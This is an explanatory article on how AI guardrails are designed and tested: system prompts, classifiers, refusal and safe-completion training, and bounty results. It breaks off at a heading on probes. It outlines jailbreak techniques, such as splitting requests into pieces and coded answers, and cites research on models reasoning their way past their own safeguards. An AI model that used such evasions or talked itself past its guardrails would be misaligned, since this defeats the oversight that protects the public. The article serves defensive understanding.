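# Guardrails on AI systems: how they are designed and tested, and why their details are often secret

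## What guardrails are and where they act in an AI system

Guardrails are measures that prevent, block or limit harmful outputs or actions of an AI system that people are already using. For example, a shop may restrict its customer-service bot to orders and returns, a bank's chatbot may remove account numbers from its replies, and a large general-purpose model may refuse to help anyone build a chemical weapon. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, usually call these measures "safeguards".

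Some guardrails change the AI model itself, but many sit outside it and would be missing if someone ran the model alone. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes an AI model, the trained neural network, from an AI system, a product that has the model integrated into it. A person typing into a chat window is using the system, which includes the model, accounts, background instructions, filters and logs.

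### How far the word stretches

In business software, "guardrail" is a broad term. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, use it for policies, technical controls and monitoring, and place guardrails in data, models, applications and infrastructure. Their everyday examples are filters. One checks each sentence of the user's text and the model's output for hate speech, abuse and profanity, and either blocks what it finds or replaces it with a notice. Another looks for phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers. If these filters fail, they can embarrass a company or expose a customer's information, but few attackers will spend weeks trying to get past a profanity filter on a shopping assistant.

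The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a narrower definition, which covers technical interventions that developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) use to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of such developers, concentrates on a few severe dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. If guardrails against these dangers fail, people who never used the product could be hurt, and the people trying to get past them may be professionals. Most of the dispute about secrecy concerns guardrails of this kind.

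### What falls outside the term

Guardrails are distinct from a model's general good conduct. Developers train models to be honest and to stay within the task at hand, and they call a model aligned when this training succeeds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as the main means of preventing misbehaviour by the model itself, and monitoring as an additional layer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company hopes to align future models so well that the monitors never fire. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is a borderline case because it shapes the model's conduct in order to block particular harms. Developers list it among their safeguards, and it makes sense to count it as a guardrail.

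Filtering the training data is a related method. It aims to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so that guardrails have less to block. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that users can put the missing knowledge back through further training or by supplying it in the prompt.

Protecting a model from theft is a separate subject from guardrails, but the two are related because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can run it without any of the developer's filters. The AI Security Institute leaves protection against theft out of its principles. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections against weapons-related misuse and treats theft as one of several ways around them, but an unlikely one.

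Ordinary access controls on data are harder to classify. Krantz and Jonker would count them as guardrails, but banks used them to stop clerks from opening records they had no reason to see long before banks had chatbots. An access control becomes a guardrail on AI when it limits what a model can reach on somebody's behalf, for instance when an assistant can look up only the accounts that its user may see.

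### The path of a request

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital asks Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, to check the code for the hospital's login page for weaknesses and then write a program that exploits any it finds. The engineer wants to convince a sceptical manager that the flaw is real, but a criminal with a copy of the code could make the same request.

Some guardrails act on the user's account, before the system considers the wording of a request. A developer can refuse to open an account, close it, or attach conditions to it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is adding account trust signals to its checks, and people with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI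 assesses as higher risk. These checks are limited by what the developer knows about its customers. In June 2026, US government export controls required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The request then joins the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer, or the business that built the product, places before the user's words. The hospital's coding tool might have a system prompt that limits it to the hospital's own software. A system prompt stops a request only if the model follows it, and developers can train models to rank system-level safety instructions above others. System prompts need not be secret. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to prevent users from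 extracting them.

The next guardrails are classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that score text for harm. Those on Opus 5 check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A file of old attack code in the hospital's repository could therefore trigger one even if the engineer's request was harmless. Anthropic lists exploit generation among the requests that may trigger the cybersecurity classifier and source code scanning among the uses that remain open, so the engineer's first task should pass and the second may well not. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually reruns it on Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, and displays a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safety checks, which may also block the request. The system blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.

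If the text gets through, the model itself may answer, answer in part or decline. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish such a refusal from a classifier block in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers. The customer's software receives both under the label "refusal", and the details that would identify the classifier are sometimes empty, so anyone counting refusals from outside may not know which guardrail produced them. OpenAI has published figures for the model alone. On its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%, which still leaves about one request in twelve for some other layer to catch.

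Classifiers can also check the answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier flags the answer partway through, the text already on the screen stays there, and a fallback model continues from that point if the customer has set one up. Image generators can avoid leaving flagged output on the screen. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks the input text and pictures, then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

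When the output is an action, such as running a command or sending an email, blocking it late is much less useful because the action has already had its effect. Developers therefore put limits around the tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes sandboxes (closed environments with restricted access to networks and files), human approval before code runs, and time limits on autonomous work. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop what looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. If the task runs through the API, the interface by which other software calls the model, it stops. These classifiers are meant to catch a model that oversteps its authority even when its user meant no harm.

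The last place guardrails act is the log, where people or programs can search stored traffic for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic notes that its offline classifiers can outperform the live ones because they face looser limits on delay and computation. A later review cannot take back an answer, but it can lead the developer to close an account, repair a classifier or, in severe cases, call the police. This review depends on keeping the data. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's more capable models, noted that customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable. Opus 5 is compatible with an option called Zero Data Retention, which leaves much less to review.

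### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The AI Security Institute sorts all these measures into three groups. Access safeguards keep threat actors out of the system. System safeguards prevent a threat actor who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. In the hospital example, the account check is an access safeguard. The system prompt, the screening, the model's refusal and the limits on tools are system safeguards, and the log is mostly a maintenance safeguard.

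The groups of guardrails depend on one another. OpenAI gives higher-risk accounts a stricter model, so what the company knows about access changes how the system behaves. Anthropic lets some customers, whom it has vetted manually, use models without the live classifiers.

A good deal of the work on guardrails is maintenance, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's 2025 plan against weapons misuse had six parts. Two were the live classifiers and the vetting of exempt customers. The other four were offline monitoring, a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, hired firms that watch forums and black markets, and a set of rapid responses. These four exist largely to find and repair failures in the first two.

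The division also gives the subject an order. System safeguards come first because someone has to write down what a system should block before anyone can train a model to refuse it, build a classifier to detect it, or decide how strict that classifier should be. Access safeguards come next because the rules must exist before a customer can earn an exemption from them. Testing and repair come last because they depend on both kinds of safeguards being in place.

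Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without most of these guardrails. Whoever runs a copy controls the accounts, filters and logs, and can leave them out. The guardrails trained into the model remain, but users can remove them by training it further. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes many safeguards as "largely infeasible" once the weights are public.

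### Errors and jailbreaks

A guardrail can block too much or too little. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, as when a patient asks Claude Fable 5 to explain a blood test and gets a weaker model instead. Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier on more carefully written rules, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. For example, someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen describes the job as vaccine work, and the system helps.

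An honest researcher and a would-be poisoner may send an AI system the same request because, as Anthropic points out, making live vaccines requires scientists to grow the pathogen. Developers call such requests dual use. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a system that judges only content cannot reliably separate harmless requests from harmful ones, because the same request can be either depending on its context. Making a classifier stricter or laxer would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The paper proposes checking the user's authorisation when the model draws on its knowledge of a field such as virology.

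Some false negatives are accidental, and others result from a jailbreak, a way of prompting a system that gets past its guardrails. For example, a model may refuse to write ransomware but comply when the user puts the same request in a different context. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. A public challenge run by Anthropic, with eight questions about chemical weapons, illustrates the difference. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic is most concerned about those four because it expects that an amateur trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

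### How anyone knows, and what has to stay hidden

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it still thought somebody would probably find one eventually. Developers usually respond with defence in depth, which means using several imperfect guardrails together so that one can catch what another misses. Combining guardrails makes it harder to tell how well the whole system works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says it is often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harm, partly because companies build and release models so quickly that safeguards are difficult to evaluate under realistic conditions.

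The other recurring question is how much of a guardrail must stay hidden for it to work. Outsiders checking a guardrail and attackers trying to defeat it would often want the same documents. Anthropic published its 2025 safeguards report with parts removed, citing company secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers. The AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards built by others, also withholds some of its methods. Yet Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, and apparently did not think this would reveal too much.

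Hiding how a guardrail works is also different from hiding that it exists. Fable 5 launched with a guardrail on work towards building frontier language models, and users could not see when it was acting. After an outcry from AI researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the guardrail visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. On the later Opus 5.5, a similar classifier passes the request to a less capable model, and the user is told.

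## Writing the rules and training the model to follow them

A rule such as "never help with a cyberattack" is hard to apply, even though it is easy to agree on. Security staff attack their own employers' systems as part of their job, students take apart old computer viruses, and users rarely prove who they are. Before developers can train a model on such a rule, they have to decide which harms it covers, how to treat borderline cases, who gets an exception, and what to assume about unknown users.

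### From published principles to working policies

The broadest rules are public. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles and requirements for how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant is meant to give it those values.

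Neither document can settle most individual requests, so both companies also write more detailed policies. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec has principles for how models should behave with teenagers, and the company turns these into age-specific provisions in its safety policies, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Teenagers face stricter limits than adults on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods, among other things. The provisions apply to anyone OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, so adults it mistakes for teenagers get the stricter limits too.

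OpenAI also sorts sensitive prompts into harm categories, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy, and writes a specification for each that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewrote the one for illicit wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new policy instead rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can both count. Someone who asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves may get a broad overview of commonly known methods, but no working procedure. As an exception, if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should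 withhold even general information that it would give to anyone else.

OpenAI treats these category policies as internal. Its research papers show them in summary, or in fragments that appear in a model's reasoning. Anthropic has a public Usage Policy that lists prohibited uses, and for cybersecurity it has also published the more detailed rules.

### Anthropic's four groups of cybersecurity requests

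When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back after the June 2026 suspension, it listed in detail what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic wrote the list for these separate screening models rather than for training Fable 5 itself, but anyone training a model on which cybersecurity requests to refuse would have to make the same distinctions.

| Group | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
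|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems through their computers | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
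| Benign use | Debugging ordinary code; installing security patches | Allow |

Anthropic accepts that even the prohibited group is dual use to some extent. For example, defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, but the company blocks this because real attackers do it so often and the potential harm is so high. It puts skills in this group when they offer far more to attackers than to defenders.

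Asymmetry does not help with the high-risk group, because a penetration tester and a criminal hacker take the same steps. Anthropic distinguishes them by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", which a classifier usually cannot determine from the conversation. Anthropic therefore assumes the worse case and blocks these requests from the general public, so professionals get an exception through special access rather than by how they word a request.

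The policy makes some very fine distinctions. It treats taking malware apart to see how it works as benign but prohibits debugging malware, because fixing the bugs makes the malware work better. Cheating in video games, solving captchas and scams that involve no malware all fall outside the policy. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

Anthropic found searching software for vulnerabilities particularly hard to classify. Defenders need to find flaws in order to fix them, and the company shares the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. Anthropic therefore blocked automatic exploit writing and divided the search for flaws by uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what people can already do with other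 tools. It put finding flaws that many widely available models can find in the low-risk group, because Fable 5's help adds little for an attacker and still lets a defender fix the flaw. Finding flaws that only Fable 5 can find went in the high-risk group, because anyone who got past the guardrails would have something that no defender had prepared for.

The reasoning is sound, but the rule is hard to apply. A classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is for other companies' models to find, often before anyone has found it, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. By September 2026 Anthropic had adopted a simpler rule for the successor model, Fable 5.1. It lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which software ships. Defenders normally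 have the source code for their own software, which attackers often lack. The rule also blocks some people who, Anthropic concedes, have innocent reasons to search a binary. It may be less precise than the earlier rule, but a classifier can apply it by checking whether the material is source code or a binary.

### Refusal examples and preference training

Written rules don't affect a model's behavior until developers train the model on them. A newly pretrained model has learned to continue text but not to follow safety rules, so it may respond to a request for bomb-making instructions by providing them. The training methods that developers settled on before 2025 correct this in two stages, and most current training still includes both.

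In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests and write or select the answer they want for each. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a refusal. Training then adjusts the model until it tends to produce such answers itself. The second stage is preference training. People compare several answers to the same question and mark the best one, developers use these choices to create a reward signal that scores answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a later variant, another AI system supplies the feedback, guided by written principles. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022.

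Having people label thousands of answers is slow and expensive, which explains the appeal of the AI-assisted variant. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a deeper limitation of both versions. The people or systems marking the answers may follow a written policy, but the model is never shown that policy in training and has to infer the rules from the marks alone. A student who learned the law only from verdicts would have a similar problem, and would probably do badly on an unfamiliar kind of case.

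### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's remedy, announced in December 2024 with its o-series of reasoning models, was to teach the model the text of the policy. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI wanted that reasoning to include the relevant rule. The training runs as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data at all.
2. It gives this model a set of sensitive prompts, each with the policy for that category of harm placed in front of it. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results so that OpenAI can discard the poor ones.
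3. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the surviving examples and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the bare prompt, the reasoning that cites the policy, and the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that can read the policy and score new answers against it.

The deletion in the third step matters most because it leaves the policy in the reasoning but not in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it. The developer also doesn't have to attach a long rule book to every conversation. In OpenAI's published example, a user disguised a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple letter code. The o1 model decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and refused.

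OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded. On one test of jailbreak prompts and another of harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, o1 improved on the best available trade-off by complying with fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Earlier methods had usually reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. The result is two years old and came from the company that invented the method, but OpenAI's later training builds on it.

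### Safe completions

A model that has learned the policy can still misapply it. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment to either comply or refuse, two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 supplied the figures. The second opened with a question about how to light the material, and o3 refused. The model based its decision on the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the content of the answer, so a malicious user could get the figures by choosing the first wording.

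Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, moves the judgement to the answer. The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response where there used to be two. The model can answer fully, give high-level guidance that leaves out the operational detail, or decline while offering a reason and an alternative. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one reward model scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

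*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores show the effect of multiplying helpfulness by safety. A complete set of ignition figures might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. An answer that withholds the figures but directs the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6, and training would favour it. Multiplying the scores means that a very useful answer can't make up for being dangerous, as it could if OpenAI added them.

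GPT-5 gave roughly the third answer to the engineering version of the request. One drawback is that a licensed display operator who would have got the numbers from o3 now has to look them up. The user's intent still matters, because the model refuses users who say they want to do harm.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the smaller models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful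 in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The method itself therefore seems to make answers much more helpful but only slightly safer. On openly malicious requests for illicit help, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe by OpenAI's automated grading.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were less harmful, though. On a set of 620 biology-related prompts, the grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers and 14.7% of GPT-5's. This may be the most useful of the results, because no training method has eliminated unsafe answers.

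OpenAI still trains and measures its models this way. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the company's safety evaluations, which mainly measured the share of safe completions. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the scores do not show how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

### Where trained refusals fall short

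Trained behaviour generalises unevenly, and the two wordings put to o3 are one example. A model can also give different answers to the same wording. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small open models on policy-based reasoning written by other, mostly larger models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt in a set. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. This is encouraging about the models' typical behaviour, but a determined user can ask again. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each try is independent, ten tries give about a 65% chance of at least one answer.

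The unsafe answers seemed to come from the model as it was before safety training, since internally they stayed closer to that older version than the safe answers did. When Pathmanathan and Huang picked the answer least like the older version from each set of eight, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, with some loss in mathematics and general knowledge. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. But the Frontier Model Forum makes the same general point that safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities alone, and it notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the training.

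Training on harmless material can also weaken a model's guardrails. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on benign reasoning problems became more compliant. Without any trickery from the user, they reasoned their way past their guardrails by concluding that a request was less harmful than it looked. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data largely fixed this. Developers therefore cannot assume that refusals trained once will survive later training on other subjects.

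Another weakness is how early in an answer a model decides whether to refuse. Earlier research found that when models reply without reasoning, the first few words largely determine whether they refuse. If an attacker can influence those words, the rest of the answer tends to follow. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps by giving the model time to reconsider. The study used four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers trained a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each model's state at the first token of its reasoning. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with up to 88% accuracy, giving refusals and compliances equal weight. The text of the first token predicted almost nothing.

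Predictable decisions can be reasonable, because many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. So Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model produce several final answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed. They then compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome either way, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the four became more likely to comply with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

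This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of o1, but the two findings may be compatible. OpenAI compared o1 with other models that were trained differently, while Ri and colleagues compared each model with itself. Learning the text of the policy may have made o1 safer, and deliberating over it while answering may have added little. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the second comparison on its largest models, and the four models that Ri and colleagues tested are small.

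Refusal training also competes with helpfulness. Developers can train a model to resist each new jailbreak, but after many such patches it may start to refuse ordinary medical questions. Ri and colleagues found that published methods for making reasoning models safer worked largely by making them refuse more requests of every kind. The latest commercial models have less of this problem, but the trade-off remains. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation a little more readily than Opus 5, which matters because much of the cybersecurity policy depends on authorisation.

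Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its app, claude.ai, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. The previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had got worse in some respects at answering users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the app's system prompt. A business that builds its own product on Mythos 5.1 would have to add such instructions itself.

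Astra resists attack better than OpenAI's earlier models did. In tests where users tried to override higher-priority instructions, OpenAI found that the model kept to those instructions 99.99% of the time. It also reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which it gave to the model without the classifiers and other guardrails of the finished product. To check that training had taught the model more than a list of known attacks, OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of the training data. Astra also improved on earlier models in a harder test, where attackers could adapt over several turns and try repeatedly, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

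Even perfect refusal training would leave one difficulty, because customers with different needs all share the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. The 5.1 versions had the same arrangement. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a version of the Firefox browser. Its vetted users would want that ability, and they would have lost it if Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work from everyone. For the public version, the company leaves most of the blocking to classifiers. OpenAI trained Astra itself to treat higher-risk accounts more strictly, but the model cannot tell from a request alone which accounts those are,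 so another part of the system has to flag them.

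## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A guardrail classifier scores each request or answer by how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the text or sends it for a closer check. The classifier is separate from the main model, so a developer can retrain the classifier in response to a new attack without changing the main model.

Anthropic has published the fullest account of how to build these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that uses much less computing power. Both systems are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

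### From written rules to a score

The work starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. This is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the activities listed as harmful include acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, while those listed as harmless include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless category essential for keeping false positives down, presumably because a classifier trained only on harmful examples of chemistry may learn to block chemistry in general.

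Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests covering every category and answers them. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

The examples at this point are all plainer than attackers' requests, so Anthropic translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt around them, wraps them in known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label still applies. Anthropic also gives descriptions of known attacks to the helpful-only model and has it write new attacks, including some that run over several turns. Finally, Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests from contractors.

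The last step is to fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples until it gives high scores to the harmful ones and low scores to the rest. Anthropic first tried prompting a general model to do this, but fine-tuning let it fix particular weaknesses and use a smaller, cheaper model. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again. The classifier will still have gaps wherever the rules or the invented examples do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic would be one improvement.

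### Screening an answer while it is being written

A request is complete when it arrives, so a classifier can score all of it at once. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users expect to see the text as it is written. A classifier that waits for the end can score the whole answer, but the user sees nothing until then. Anthropic's output classifier instead produces a score at every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold.

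Judging an unfinished answer is harder than judging a complete one, because the classifier has to estimate from the opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. Suppose two answers start with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, but only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. Each label covers a complete answer, so the same paragraph is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the classifier's score for that paragraph towards 0.5, midway between harmless and harmful.

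Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving some tokens more weight in training than others. If *z*ₜ is the classifier's raw score at token *t*, before conversion to a probability, the weight of that token is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With τ = 1 and raw scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third token gets over 99% of the weight. The safety paragraph then counts for almost nothing, and the synthesis instructions count for nearly everything. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts the weight on whichever token looks most suspicious, so training punishes confident false alarms hard.

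False alarms matter more in streaming because one bad score can end an answer for good, even if the rest would have been harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word could not end an answer.

The software around a classifier must also act on its score promptly. In Anthropic's first bug bounty, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the company traced it to a bug that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

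### How the first version held up

Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inviting outsiders to get past it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single technique that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Some participants extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

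The company then built a more usable version and tried it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The system needed 23.7% more computing power with the classifiers.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened this kind of system to the public for a week, in the chemical-weapons challenge mentioned earlier. It held for five days. Four participants eventually cleared all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had something close to it. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, probably less than on the earlier bounty, which found nothing and took 4,720 hours by Sharma and colleagues' best estimate.

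The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. Even so, the challenge showed that a determined group could find a universal jailbreak in days.

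### Judging an answer together with its conversation

Further testing showed that the first version was vulnerable because one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text, and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. Anthropic had trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but some still got through.

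Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers but receive incorrect chemistry answers. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that lowers the model's performance less.

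Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that request. A mention of "food flavourings" looks harmless in the answer alone, but much less so when the request uses the phrase as code for chemical reagents.

To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight target questions. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 such techniques in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, less than half the rate. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

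### The arithmetic of two-stage screening

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a two-stage design, or cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and an expensive one reads only what the cheap one flags. The average cost per exchange is

average cost = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *p* the share of traffic that goes on to it. Assume that the cheap classifier costs 1% as much as running the main model, the expensive one costs 50%, and 5% of traffic needs both. The average is 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5% of the main model's cost. Using the expensive classifier on everything would cost 50%.

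The first classifier, which uses less compute, can be set to flag too much, because a false positive leads to a second check rather than a refusal. A false negative is more serious, since the second classifier never checks what the first has passed. If the first classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 93%, and no improvement to the second could raise that above 98%. Anthropic therefore set its first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had on record.

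In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second-stage model, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second-stage model's compute is set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

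Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as before, and none was universal. Expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, but it shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks.

### Probes

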